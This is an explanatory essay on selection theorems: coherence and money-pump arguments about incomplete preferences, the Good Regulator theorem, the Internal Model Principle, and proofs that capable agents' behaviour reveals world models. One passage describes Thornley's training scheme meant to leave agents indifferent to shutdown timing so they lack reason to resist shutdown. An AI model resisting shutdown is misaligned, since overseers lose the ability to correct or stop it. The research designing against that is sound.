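Wentworth meanwhile changed his mind about the committee. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) consider two friends, John and David, who share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they have mushroom and can get pepperoni only by going through anchovy, they stay with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

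The friends can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto with some probability, and David gives up his with another. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that a system with this sort of gap always has an incentive to close it.

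Their reasoning also applies to Thornley's ice cream example. Suppose a shop sells pistachio and plain mint every Monday, and pistachio and mint with chocolate chips every Tuesday, and a customer tosses a coin to choose each time. Over 100 weeks the customer will eat about 100 pistachio cones, 50 plain mint and 50 mint with chocolate chips. A customer who always has pistachio on Monday and mint with chocolate chips on Tuesday will eat 100 of each. This customer gets about the same amount of pistachio, and has mint with chocolate chips, which they prefer, in place of all the plain mint.

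Thornley answered in the comments that only a short-sighted agent loses out in this way. An agent that plans ahead can apply his rule to whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence that is worse than another according to every committee member. An agent that can't foresee the trades won't know what it missed and will have no reason to rewrite its preferences. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will meet, and Thornley replied that they can work with probabilities.

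Wentworth's other objection was that the rule itself makes an agent's preferences more complete over time. In the ice cream example, once the customer turns down chocolate chip for pistachio, the rule forbids plain mint from then on. The customer therefore chooses pistachio every Monday after that, and now behaves as if pistachio and chocolate chip were tied and both ranked above plain mint. A utility function can describe that ranking. Thornley granted this but thought that an agent might have to face a very wide range of choices before its preferences became complete.

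Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that some never do. He designed a similar planning rule and showed that agents with incomplete preferences who follow it avoid dominated plans, even under uncertainty. He then considered agents that keep meeting choices they hadn't foreseen, in settings without chance events. Roughly, if the agent can compare options within groups but not between them, the choice among the best options from each group stays open permanently. In the ice cream shop, that is the choice between pistachio and chocolate chip.

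Wentworth wasn't satisfied, because he cared about how an agent acts, and one that picks a plan arbitrarily and sticks to it will act from then on as though its preferences were complete. The complete class theorem partly supports him. If the committee's members take the place of the farmer's seasons, the theorem implies that a plan maximises some weighted average of the members' utilities if no other plan, even a randomised one, dominates it. So within a single known situation, an undominated agent with incomplete preferences is indistinguishable from an expected-utility maximiser. The difference appears only between situations, because the agent may settle on different weights next time.

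For markets, the dispute is about the cost of contracts. Wentworth and Lorell observe that if a market has no single utility function, somebody could make money by arranging the missing deals. Commenters replied that contracts are expensive to draw up and that bargaining can break down, especially over irreversible choices, such as which of two castaways gets the only place in a rescue boat. So real markets can probably stay incomplete for a long time without anyone passing up an easy profit.

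### What a selection process would remove

Much of this exchange is about whether an agent would choose to change its own preferences, but selection can work without the agent's consent or foresight. It can favour whichever of two ice cream customers eats less plain mint, even if neither has noticed anything. Thornley conceded that a far-sighted designer could complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, and that gradient descent might make this hard to avoid. The contract argument is therefore stronger for selected systems than for agents deciding whether to modify themselves.

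But it works only if the selection process scores chocolate chips above plain mint. A process that scores everything on one scale must also score pistachio. If pistachio scores highest, the surviving customer eats it every day, and if it scores lowest, the customer never eats it. The survivor's preferences are then complete because the process scores every option, not because of money pumps.

Training an AI system with numerical rewards is a process of this kind. Thornley notes that in a fully observed environment some deterministic policy is always optimal, so training to the optimum may leave the agent with complete preferences. He wants to prevent this because an agent with no preference about when people shut it down would have no reason to resist shutdown. He proposes giving the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing courses of action that end after the same number of steps, while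 hiding its earlier choices from it. The agent then does best by choosing the length at random. He and his co-authors found that the method works well on simple agents. Selection can evidently produce incomplete preferences if somebody designs the rewards to favour them.

Human feedback, by contrast, pushes models towards complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare answers for AI training generally have to pick one and cannot record that they find the two incomparable. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which estimates utility functions for language models, counts preferences as coherent only if they are complete. Finding complete preferences in a model trained on forced choices would be weak evidence that selection had removed a dominated strategy, since the training data contained no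 examples of incomparable answers.

Selection may fail to remove a strategy even when it is dominated. Bales gives the example of company boards, which face fierce competition and often decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences run in a circle like the taxi passenger's. Boards have kept majority voting anyway, presumably because nobody can offer them the full series of trades that would exploit this, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk. Perfectly consistent choice can also require an impossible amount of computation, and the effort of removing inconsistencies might do more good elsewhere, for instance in teaching a trading system about the stock market.

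Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds as a prediction about behaviour. But he expects selection only to push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, and mostly in situations that they meet often and where others could gain from their mistakes. The same should hold for animals. A bird that chooses among the same few kinds of berry every day has probably evolved to rank them consistently, but selection hasn't shaped how it would rank berries that its ancestors never saw.

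## Must a successful controller contain a model of what it controls?

The coherence theorems are about an agent's choices, and many kinds of machinery could produce consistent choices. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a quantity at a desired value, has results that seem to describe the machinery itself. A regulator, or controller, is whatever keeps the quantity there, such as a thermostat. The best-known result is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), which concluded that engineers must model the systems they regulate, and that a brain which regulates well must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

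The theorem proves much less than its title states, but writers still repeat the slogan. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues that regulation isn't enough for consciousness, accepts that regulation requires a model and counts a thermostat as having one.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, a system is in a random state $S$, the regulator observes $S$ and produces an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z = \psi(R,S)$. The regulator may choose its action at random. It succeeds if it minimises the entropy $H(Z)$, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest successful regulators, meaning those with no needless randomness, follow a rule $R = h(S)$, where the function $h$ assigns one action to each state.

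Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, illustrates the proof with three states, three actions and three outcomes:

| | State $s_1$ | State $s_2$ | State $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action $r_1$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
| Action $r_2$ | $z_3$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
| Action $r_3$ | $z_2$ | $z_1$ | $z_1$ |

Suppose the states are equally likely, and a regulator takes $r_2$ in state $s_2$ and $r_3$ in state $s_3$, but tosses a coin between $r_1$ and $r_2$ in state $s_1$. It gets $z_1$ five times in six and $z_3$ otherwise, an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it always takes $r_1$ in state $s_1$, it always gets $z_1$, and the entropy is zero. In general, moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one lowers the entropy. A successful regulator therefore randomises only between actions that lead to the same outcome, as $r_2$ and $r_3$ do in state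 $s_2$. The simplest of these regulators don't randomise at all, because randomising between such actions doesn't change the outcome.

The proof puts no restriction on $h$, which may be constant. For example, $S$ could be the weather outside a photographer's darkroom, $R$ the position of the window blind and $Z$ the brightness of the room. If the photographer nails the blind shut, the room is dark in all weathers. The entropy of $Z$ is zero and the blind's position is not random, so the blind is a good regulator by Conant and Ashby's definition, although its position carries no information about the weather. Harwood points out that it makes little sense to call such a regulator a model.

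A regulator that just copies $S$ also counts as a model if copying gives the best results. Wentworth (2021) makes this objection in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, and adds that Conant and Ashby assume the regulator already knows the state perfectly, so it has nothing left to work out. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a useful outcome, since a thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350°F produces low entropy too. Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledged that other regulators may do equally well without being "models", and are only more complex than they need to be. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) sets the theorem aside because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

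### Regulators that see only part of the system

Wentworth removed the assumption of perfect knowledge by giving the regulator some data $X$, such as a barometer reading, in place of the state $S$. He also replaced the goal of low entropy with high expected utility. The best action then depends on the data only through the posterior $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each state given the data. If two readings imply the same chance of rain, the same action is best after both, and a regulator that treats them differently is needlessly complicated.

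He wasn't sure this would still hold for entropy. Someone maximising expected utility can choose an action for each reading separately, but entropy depends on all the readings together. For example, if a heating system always makes a room hot after one reading and cold after another, the temperature is predictable once the reading is known, but it still varies from day to day.

Alfred Harwood settled the matter in January 2025 with *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Suppose that after some reading a regulator takes one action with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. Let $A$ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took the first action after that reading, and $B$ the distribution if it always took the second, with its behaviour after other readings unchanged. Its actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and mixing never reduces entropy below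 the average:

$$H\big(qA + (1-q)B\big) \;\ge\; q\,H(A) + (1-q)\,H(B).$$

One of the two fixed choices therefore does at least as well as randomising, and does strictly better unless $A$ and $B$ are identical. The same reasoning applies to two readings with the same posterior. So a regulator that minimises entropy without needless complexity chooses its action as a function of the posterior, even when chance also affects the outcome.

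Harwood stresses that this conclusion is about behaviour. The regulator behaves as if it calculates the posterior and then discards the reading, but it may do neither. The nailed blind still fits this conclusion, because a constant position is also a function of the posterior.

### Memory before the task is known

Wentworth's main repair, which became known as the Gooder Regulator theorem, gives the regulator a memory. The regulator first receives data $X$ and stores some information about it, $M$. It then receives a second input $Y$, which determines the task, and must choose its action using only $M$ and $Y$. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally and that $M$ holds as little information as optimal action allows.

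The tasks must also be varied enough. Whenever two possible values of the early data give different posteriors, there must be at least one task for which the best action differs between them. Under these conditions, for any two values $x$ and $x'$ of the early data,

$$M(x) = M(x') \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(S \mid X = x) = P(S \mid X = x').$$

The proof is short. If two values give the same posterior, the same actions are best for every task, so a memory that told them apart would hold more than it needs. If they give different posteriors, some task requires different actions, and a memory that aliased them would make the regulator fail at it. (Wentworth assumes a single best strategy, which avoids complications with ties.)

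For example, suppose an agent sees three tosses of a coin whose bias it doesn't know, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. After $h$ heads, the posterior density of a bias $\theta$ towards heads is proportional to $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{3-h}$, which depends on the number of heads but not on their order. The eight possible sequences therefore give only four posteriors, and the chance of heads on the next toss is $(h+1)/5$. Now suppose somebody offers the agent a ticket that pays \$1 if the next toss is heads. The price is 30, 50 or 70 cents, and the agent learns which only after the three tosses.

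| Heads seen | Sequences | Chance of heads next | Buy at 30 cents? | Buy at 50 cents? | Buy at 70 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | 0.2 | No | No | No |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 0.4 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | HHH | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two rows differ at some price, so the agent must distinguish all four head counts. Two bits are enough for this, while recording the tosses in order would take three. If the price is always 50 cents, the agent only has to say whether heads is more likely than tails. It can then record just whether at least two tosses came up heads, which takes one bit but is not enough to determine the posterior.

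In this example, an agent's memory can be "equivalent to the posterior" even if the agent never calculates a probability. It could store the number of heads, one of four arbitrary symbols, or its row of answers from the table. The theorem determines which differences in the data are kept in memory, but not how they are encoded. It is still a structural result, unlike Harwood's, because it describes something inside the agent. Wentworth gets this by assuming that everything the agent knows about $X$ must pass through a memory.

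One reader of Wentworth's post took it as a fairly rigorous argument that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments. The theorem's lower limit on memory supports this, because with varied tasks an optimal agent can't lose anything that affects the posterior. The upper limit depends on a penalty for storing information, which ordinary training doesn't usually impose directly. Without that penalty, an agent could remember all three tosses in order and bet just as well. The theorem also assumes exact optimality, which a trained network is unlikely to reach, but more recent theorems derive limits on memory from low regret instead.

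### Why a thermostat needs an integrator

A critic commenting on Harwood's generalisation asked for a practical example and argued that a room thermostat regulates perfectly well without modelling anything. Harwood replied that his theorem concerns a toy model and that he couldn't think of an example that would meet all the objections. A thermostat responds repeatedly to the temperature it controls, whereas the regulators in these theorems act once without observing the outcome. For systems that run through time, Harwood recommended the Internal Model Principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s.

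Let $e$ be the number of degrees by which a room falls short of its target temperature. The cold outside removes $d$ degrees an hour and the heater adds $u$, so the shortfall changes at the rate $\dot e = d - u$. A proportional thermostat sets the heater according to the present shortfall, $u = ke$. The room settles when the heater matches the loss, which happens at

$$e = \frac{d}{k}.$$

If $d = 2$ and $k = 4$, the room stays half a degree too cold for as long as the weather stays the same. A larger $k$ reduces the error but can't remove it, because with no error the heater would be off.

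An integrating thermostat also keeps a running total of past error, $q$, with $\dot q = e$ and $u = ke + cq$. While the room is too cold, the total grows and adds to the heater's output. The system can come to rest only when $e = 0$. At that point $cq = d$, so the stored total matches the cold outside, even though the thermostat has no outdoor sensor.

Now let the heat loss rise and fall by 2 degrees an hour over a 24-hour cycle. With $k = c = 4$, the integrating thermostat leaves the room swinging by about 0.13 degrees either side of its target indefinitely. To remove the swing, the controller needs an internal oscillator with the same period, such as a quantity that obeys

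$$\ddot q + \omega^2 q = e, \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{24\text{ hours}}.$$

This behaves like a pendulum pushed by the error. If an error with a 24-hour rhythm persisted, it would push in time with the pendulum's swing and make the pendulum swing ever wider. That can't happen in a stable system, so the error must die away. The pendulum then keeps swinging without further pushes, and the heater can use its motion to cancel the daily cycle.

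When $e = 0$, the integrator obeys $\dot q = 0$, the equation of a constant disturbance, and the oscillator obeys $\ddot q = -\omega^2 q$, the equation of a sinusoidal one. In the principle, an "internal model" is a part of the controller that, with no input, produces signals of the same kind as the disturbance.

### The conditions of the Internal Model Principle

Wonham (2018) divides the principle into two assertions. The first is that a controller that regulates perfectly by feeding back its error must have an internal model. The second is that if regulation stays perfect after small changes to the system, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model. The second assertion requires this robustness because a controller can also regulate perfectly when its settings happen to be right. For example, a thermostat with $u = ke + 2$ and no integrator holds the room exactly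 at its target while $d$ is 2. If a draught raises $d$ to 2.5, the room ends up an eighth of a degree too cold.

Francis and Wonham's original proof covers linear systems, and later versions are far more abstract. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, list four assumptions behind one of them:

- The world divides into an environment that runs on its own, a plant (the thing under control) and a controller.
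- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller runs without needing information from the plant.
- Once everything has settled, the state of the environment fixes the state of everything else.

The third assumption fails when there is noise. If random draughts keep disturbing the room and the thermostat only has to keep the temperature within a degree of its target, it must go on reacting to the temperature. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they can still prove that the controller's behaviour is a simplified version of the behaviour of the whole system, controller included, but not of the environment alone.

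José Faustino explains a similar version in two posts. In *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* (2025), a robot moves right along the whole numbers, one step at a time, and a controller has just two states, "even" and "odd". By alternating between them, the controller can always match whether the robot's position is even or odd, without further input. It therefore simulates the robot in a weak sense, but doesn't record where the robot is or that it is moving right. To get a faithful model, Faustino adds an observability condition, which requires any two states of the environment to eventually produce different observations. The controller then needs at least as many states as the environment.

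These assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. Harwood largely concedes this in his explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*. He says the contribution of Wonham and his colleagues is the claim that real controllers meet the assumptions when they regulate successfully. In *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II*, Faustino reports that non-trivial examples are hard to find. He doesn't consider the abstract version a proper selection theorem yet, partly because it can't grade controllers that regulate imperfectly. He wants a proof that approximate regulation requires an approximate model.

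### Integral feedback in bacteria

The bacterium *E. coli* provides the best-known evidence that evolution has produced such a controller. Once the sugar concentration stops changing, the controller returns the cell's internal signal to its baseline, which biologists call adaptation. This depends on methyl groups, small chemical tags that enzymes attach to the cell's receptors and remove again.

Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a mechanism in 1997. In a simplified form, one enzyme adds tags at a constant rate $r$, and another removes them at a rate proportional to the receptors' activity $A$. If $m$ is the number of tags, then

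$$\dot m = r - bA.$$

Adding sugar shifts the activity, and the number of tags then changes until the activity returns to $r/b$, whatever the new sugar concentration. The number of tags accumulates the difference between the two rates, just as $q$ accumulates the thermostat's error.

If this account is right, changing the amounts of the enzymes should move the baseline, since it changes $r/b$, but the cell should still return to it. Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by altering the concentrations of the proteins involved. The cells' steady behaviour and the time they took to adapt varied strongly, but the precision of their adaptation did not. A mechanism that relied on finely balanced quantities would have lost its precision. In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that Barkai and Leibler's model has integral feedback built into its structure, and argued that robust, exact adaptation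 requires some form of it.

Barkai and Leibler started from the biochemistry, so the theorem explains this mechanism only after the fact. Predicting it would have required knowing that evolution had selected for precise adaptation even when the amounts of protein differ between cells. The internal model is also tiny and represents only a constant background, so a steadily rising concentration leaves a lasting error. That error is useful to the bacterium because it indicates that the cell is swimming in the right direction.

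### Five meanings of "model"

| Result | What "model" means | A very simple case that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Good Regulator theorem | The action is a function of the system's state | A blind nailed shut |
| Harwood's generalisation | The action is a function of the posterior | The same blind |
| Gooder Regulator theorem | The memory separates early data exactly when the posteriors differ | An empty memory, if the data are uninformative |
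| Internal Model Principle | Part of the controller runs by the same rule as the disturbance | One stored number, if the disturbance is constant |
| Good Regulator theorem for embodied agents | An observer can assign the controller beliefs that update consistently | A doorstop |

The last row comes from *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), in which Virgo, Biehl and colleagues wanted a result that covers every successful regulator. They define what the regulator "believes" in each internal state as the set of environment states that can occur alongside it while regulation continues. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the regulator does and senses. The beliefs are about the environment even if the regulator's goals concern its own condition, such as body temperature.

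The theorem is general enough to cover even a doorstop, which has one state and so a single, unchanging "belief" that the door is somewhere it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept that calling this a model may be pointless, and they regard the beliefs as partly the observer's choice. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, raises a similar problem for the older results. He argues that the Good Regulator theorem and the Internal Model Principle both apply to systems that use no internal model, so neither is evidence that an agent needs one.

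That criticism is right about the general slogan, but the integrating thermostat does contain a measurable physical quantity that matches the disturbance. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and place most interesting systems somewhere in between. Varied tasks push a system towards the detective's end, since a doorstop would fail if the door had to stay open on some days and close on others.

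## Can a world model be recovered from a capable agent's behaviour?

The more varied an agent's tasks, the more its choices depend on how its surroundings work. If the tasks are varied enough, an observer may be able to recover a world model from those choices, meaning enough information to predict the results of the agent's actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved this for agents that cope with changes in their surroundings and for agents that can pursue many different goals.

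### Coping with changed surroundings

A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. It predicts what will happen when someone intervenes to change a variable, which a list of correlations does not. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which performs well after a large enough range of such interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. The paper describes this result as a more precise, causal version of the Good Regulator theorem.

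For example, suppose a gardener scores a point for correctly guessing, without looking, whether the lawn is wet. The lawn is wet 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on. A neighbour either turns the sprinkler on, with probability $q$, or dries the lawn completely. The gardener knows $q$ but not which the neighbour did. The lawn is wet with probability $0.9q$, so the best guess changes from "dry" to "wet" when $q$ rises above 5/9. An observer who sees the guess change there can divide 0.5 by 5/9 to recover the 90% figure.

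Now suppose the neighbour turns the sprinkler off with probability $q$, and otherwise soaks the lawn. The lawn is dry with probability $0.8q$, so the best guess changes from "wet" to "dry" at $q = 5/8$, where $0.8q = 1/2$. The observer can work out the 0.8 from this switching point. Just by watching the gardener guess, the observer has now learned that turning the sprinkler off cuts the chance of a wet lawn from 90% to 20%.

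The proof extends this method to every variable that influences the agent's score, including variables the agent never sees. An observer can recover the whole causal model of these variables from an optimal agent's decisions. If the agent falls slightly short of the best expected score, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

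The theorem depends on several strong assumptions. The agent must do well after interventions on every variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of those interventions. It is also told what the intervention was, but this makes its task easier, so an agent that copes with unannounced changes needs at least as much knowledge. The best decision must depend on the environment. The method also fails in rare, finely balanced environments, for instance where a variable affects how widely the score varies but not its average. Finally, the agent's decision can't affect the environment, so the theorem covers a weather forecaster but not a robot. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to hold without this last condition.

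Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there immediately, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. But no real doctor would do well after every change to every variable, so the example doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and Everitt expect that agents which cope with fewer changes will have learned part of the causal model, but don't prove how much.

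### Making an agent choose between bets

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do change the environment. They assume a fully observed environment with finitely many states and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that stay the same over time. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. Its policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action.

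A goal is a sequence of steps. A step could be, for example, taking an action now, reaching a state at the next moment or reaching a state eventually. An agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences, and the goal's depth $n$ is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if its normalised regret is at most $\delta$ on every goal of depth up to $n$.

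Suppose a door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes, and an observer wants to infer this percentage from the robot's choices. The observer sets a goal that the robot can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open on at most $k$ of five pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open on more than $k$ of five pushes. The robot has unlimited time to return to the door between pushes, so its best chance of success depends only on the door and on which arm it raises.

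| $k$ | Left arm: at most $k$ openings | Right arm: more than $k$ openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | Right |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | Right |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | Left |

A perfect robot switches arms at $k = 4$, which over five pushes gives an estimate of $4/5 = 0.8$ for the door. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 might switch at $k = 3$, because 47% is more than four-fifths of 53%. The estimate would then be $3/5 = 0.6$. But it can't switch at $k = 2$, because raising the left arm would succeed far too rarely.

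More pushes give a better estimate. Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result, and raising an arm adds one more. Five pushes therefore need a depth of 11, and 25 pushes a depth of 51. If $P$ is the true transition probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

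| True probability $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Goal depth $n$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

An observer can recover a fairly accurate model even from an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if the goals are long enough. With 500 pushes, unless $k$ is close to the expected number of openings, one of the two bets is almost certain to lose, so even a poor agent has to choose the other.

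Rare events are harder to recover. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability. With 25 pushes, a perfect robot bets on the door never opening whenever each push has less than a 2.7% chance of opening it. It therefore makes the same choices between these bets whether the door opens once in a hundred pushes or is locked. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited depth or a non-zero failure rate may not have to learn about some rare transitions. This gap is serious if a rare transition is dangerous, for example if one push in a hundred makes the robot fall down a staircase.

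The recovered probabilities are those of the real door, because the theorem is about the agent's success in the real environment. This is an advantage over the coherence theorems, which can yield probabilities as wrong as the millet farmer's.

### Goals that end at the next step

Richens and colleagues proved that behaving optimally on goals that concern only the next state reveals no transition probabilities. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the goal state. If two buttons are equally likely to light a lamp, pressing either is optimal whether the lamp lights on 1% of presses or 99%. An optimal policy for these goals shows which action is best, but it is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability. The robot's raised arm was more informative because it committed the robot to a bet on whether the door opens often or seldom,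 and a goal about the next state alone doesn't allow such a bet.

Pursuing new goals also takes less knowledge than coping with changed surroundings. Suppose a robot gardener knows how likely each combination of sprinkler (on or off) and lawn (wet or dry) is after each of its actions. It can plan to reach any combination without knowing whether the sprinkler wets the lawn or a damp lawn triggers the sprinkler. If somebody disconnected the sprinkler, the robot would need to know which is true to predict the effect on the lawn.

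### Testing the method on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error for some of their settings.

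| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited experience, since 500 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs allow only about five trials of each.

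These agents were model-based: each estimated the transition probabilities from its training and planned with the estimates. The recovery method had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover an explicit model from behaviour alone. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model ends up with an implicit one, which is the more surprising implication of the theorem.

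### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem covers only deterministic agents that observe the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, though agents that choose at random must have a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise fails at most half the time on these goals, whatever $k$ is, even though it has learned nothing about the door. Below that rate, an observer can look for the value of $k$ at which the robot becomes more likely to raise its left arm than its right. The resulting estimate is less precise than for a deterministic agent. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the largest possible error is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.032 at depth 1,001.

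The same limits hold when the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing useful at all. This is surprising, because an agent can never tell where it is if every state looks the same. But the goals have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door as often as it needs to. It only has to raise the correct arm at the start, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has done so.

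Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if delay carried a penalty. It does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, since an agent to which everything looks the same doesn't need to know the transition probabilities to do well at goals about appearances. (Nayebi has proved a version that requires only low average regret.)

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. With 25 pushes there are about 33.5 million possible sequences of results, and the original goal lists each under one of its two arms. Each of his goals offers just two sequences. Suppose the door opens on 30% of pushes. A perfect robot would rather bet on the door staying shut three times running (34%) than on its opening once (30%), but it prefers a bet on its opening once to one on its staying shut four times running (24%). Together, these choices show that the probability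 of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error with such goals shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original theorem.

### Agents that are less general

Real agents are rarely competent at every goal of a given depth. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) allows for agents that do badly on a small proportion of tasks. The recovered model covers only actions that reliably have their intended effect in a given state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as goal depth increases. But the proof assumes that failing at one task makes failure at another no more likely. This seems doubtful for real systems, since a robot with a loose wrist would fail at many related tasks together.

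Khetarpal and colleagues also used a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot arm's actions. Over four runs with three blocks, a search restricted to actions that the language model judged feasible completed the task in five steps on average. A search over all actions never completed it within the ten-step limit. This is evidence that partial models are useful for planning, but the experiment didn't extract a model from a capable agent's behaviour.

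Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, went further and considered an agent with a single goal. Suppose there are $N_s$ states and $N_a$ actions, and the observer starts out regarding every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. A deterministic policy that assigns one action to each state can take $N_a^{N_s}$ forms. By relabelling the actions in each state, one can turn any of these policies into any other, so each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal for a known reward therefore gives the observer

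$$N_s \log_2 N_a \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere.

For 20 states and five actions, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the formula gives about 46 bits. Fully describing an environment of that size takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so 46 bits is too few for even a yes-or-no answer about each. A policy can therefore be optimal for one reward and still leave nearly everything about the environment undetermined. Recovering a full model from an agent takes many goals or many changes of environment.

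### From "recoverable" to "contained"

The title *General agents contain world models* claims more than that an observer can recover such a model. In one sense the stronger claim is justified. The recovery method starts with no information about the door, and the robot has to raise an arm before it has pushed anything, so whatever makes it raise the correct arm must already be in the robot. Researchers usually look for world models inside a neural network by training a second program, called a probe, to read them from the network's internal activity. This leaves open whether the model was in the network or the probe learned it during training. The method of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because it involves no training.

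Even a robot that memorises which arm to raise for each goal has stored the information that a world model contains. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so with 25 pushes a table of 50,000 entries would cover every first move that the proof uses. For each combination, a perfect robot switches from right to left only once as $k$ increases, so the table reduces to 2,000 switching points. Each switching point gives the transition probability for its combination to within about one twenty-fifth.

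A robot with the table would always raise the correct arm, but it might have no way to use the same numbers to plan a route. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their conclusion, that the policy encodes a model, is about behaviour, and they do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Their method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, its choices may give a poor estimate of the probabilities.

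Cifuentes argues that randomness can let an agent succeed with a shallower understanding of its task, and compares this to testing whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test makes random choices and relies on well-known facts about modular arithmetic, while the AKS algorithm uses no randomness but relies on deeper facts about polynomials.

The same comparison helps show the difference between what an observer can recover from a system and what the system contains. An observer could recover a complete list of the primes up to a million by running the AKS algorithm on every number in that range, but the program contains only a rule that determines the list. Other programs reach the same answers by other rules. Likewise, an agent might contain a few laws of motion that determine thousands of transition probabilities, and an observer who recovered the probabilities would not know which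 laws the agent used.

Harwood and colleagues criticise the composite goals as unnatural, and observe that success at them amounts to modelling the transition probabilities. Choosing between more and fewer than 12 openings in 25 pushes is close to directly answering how likely the door is to open. Cifuentes's blind robot strengthens the objection, because it does well at these goals and its only skill is judging the odds at the start. Richens and colleagues believe that many other sets of tasks would work as well. But nobody has shown that ordinary tasks, such as finding food or doing a job, are varied enough to determine a full model.

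### Intelligence without representation

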